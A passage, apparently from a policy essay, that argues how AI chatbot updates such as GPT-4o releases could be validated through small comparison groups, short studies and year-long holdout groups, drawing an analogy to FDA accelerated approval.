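This is a strong objection to requiring full validation before every release, but a weaker one to the five conditions, because most of the work they require happens after the update is released. Only the comparison group has to wait for the update, and that group can be small. The 55,000 people in the example above would be less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users.

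A harder problem is that companies replace models quickly. At the pace of the GPT-4o updates, the results of a ten-month study would arrive long after the company had replaced the version tested. They would be too late to help the company decide whether to keep that version, but they would still add one data point to the record that developers need to validate ratings.

Developers could get some answers sooner. Studies lasting a few weeks, short enough to fit between updates, have already measured effects on learning and social satisfaction. A developer could also keep a small random group on one version for a year while everyone else received each update. Comparing the two groups would show the combined effect of the year's updates, but not which update caused it. The old version would still need urgent security fixes, and users should be able to leave the group.

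The FDA reserves accelerated approval for serious conditions with few good treatments, where patients have the most to lose by waiting. Most chatbot updates replace a version that already works, so the case for urgency is weaker. But a year-long study would be excessive for a small change in wording, and random audits may be enough. A developer that changes how it trains a model, or lets the model act unsupervised in people's accounts, has much more reason to meet all five conditions.
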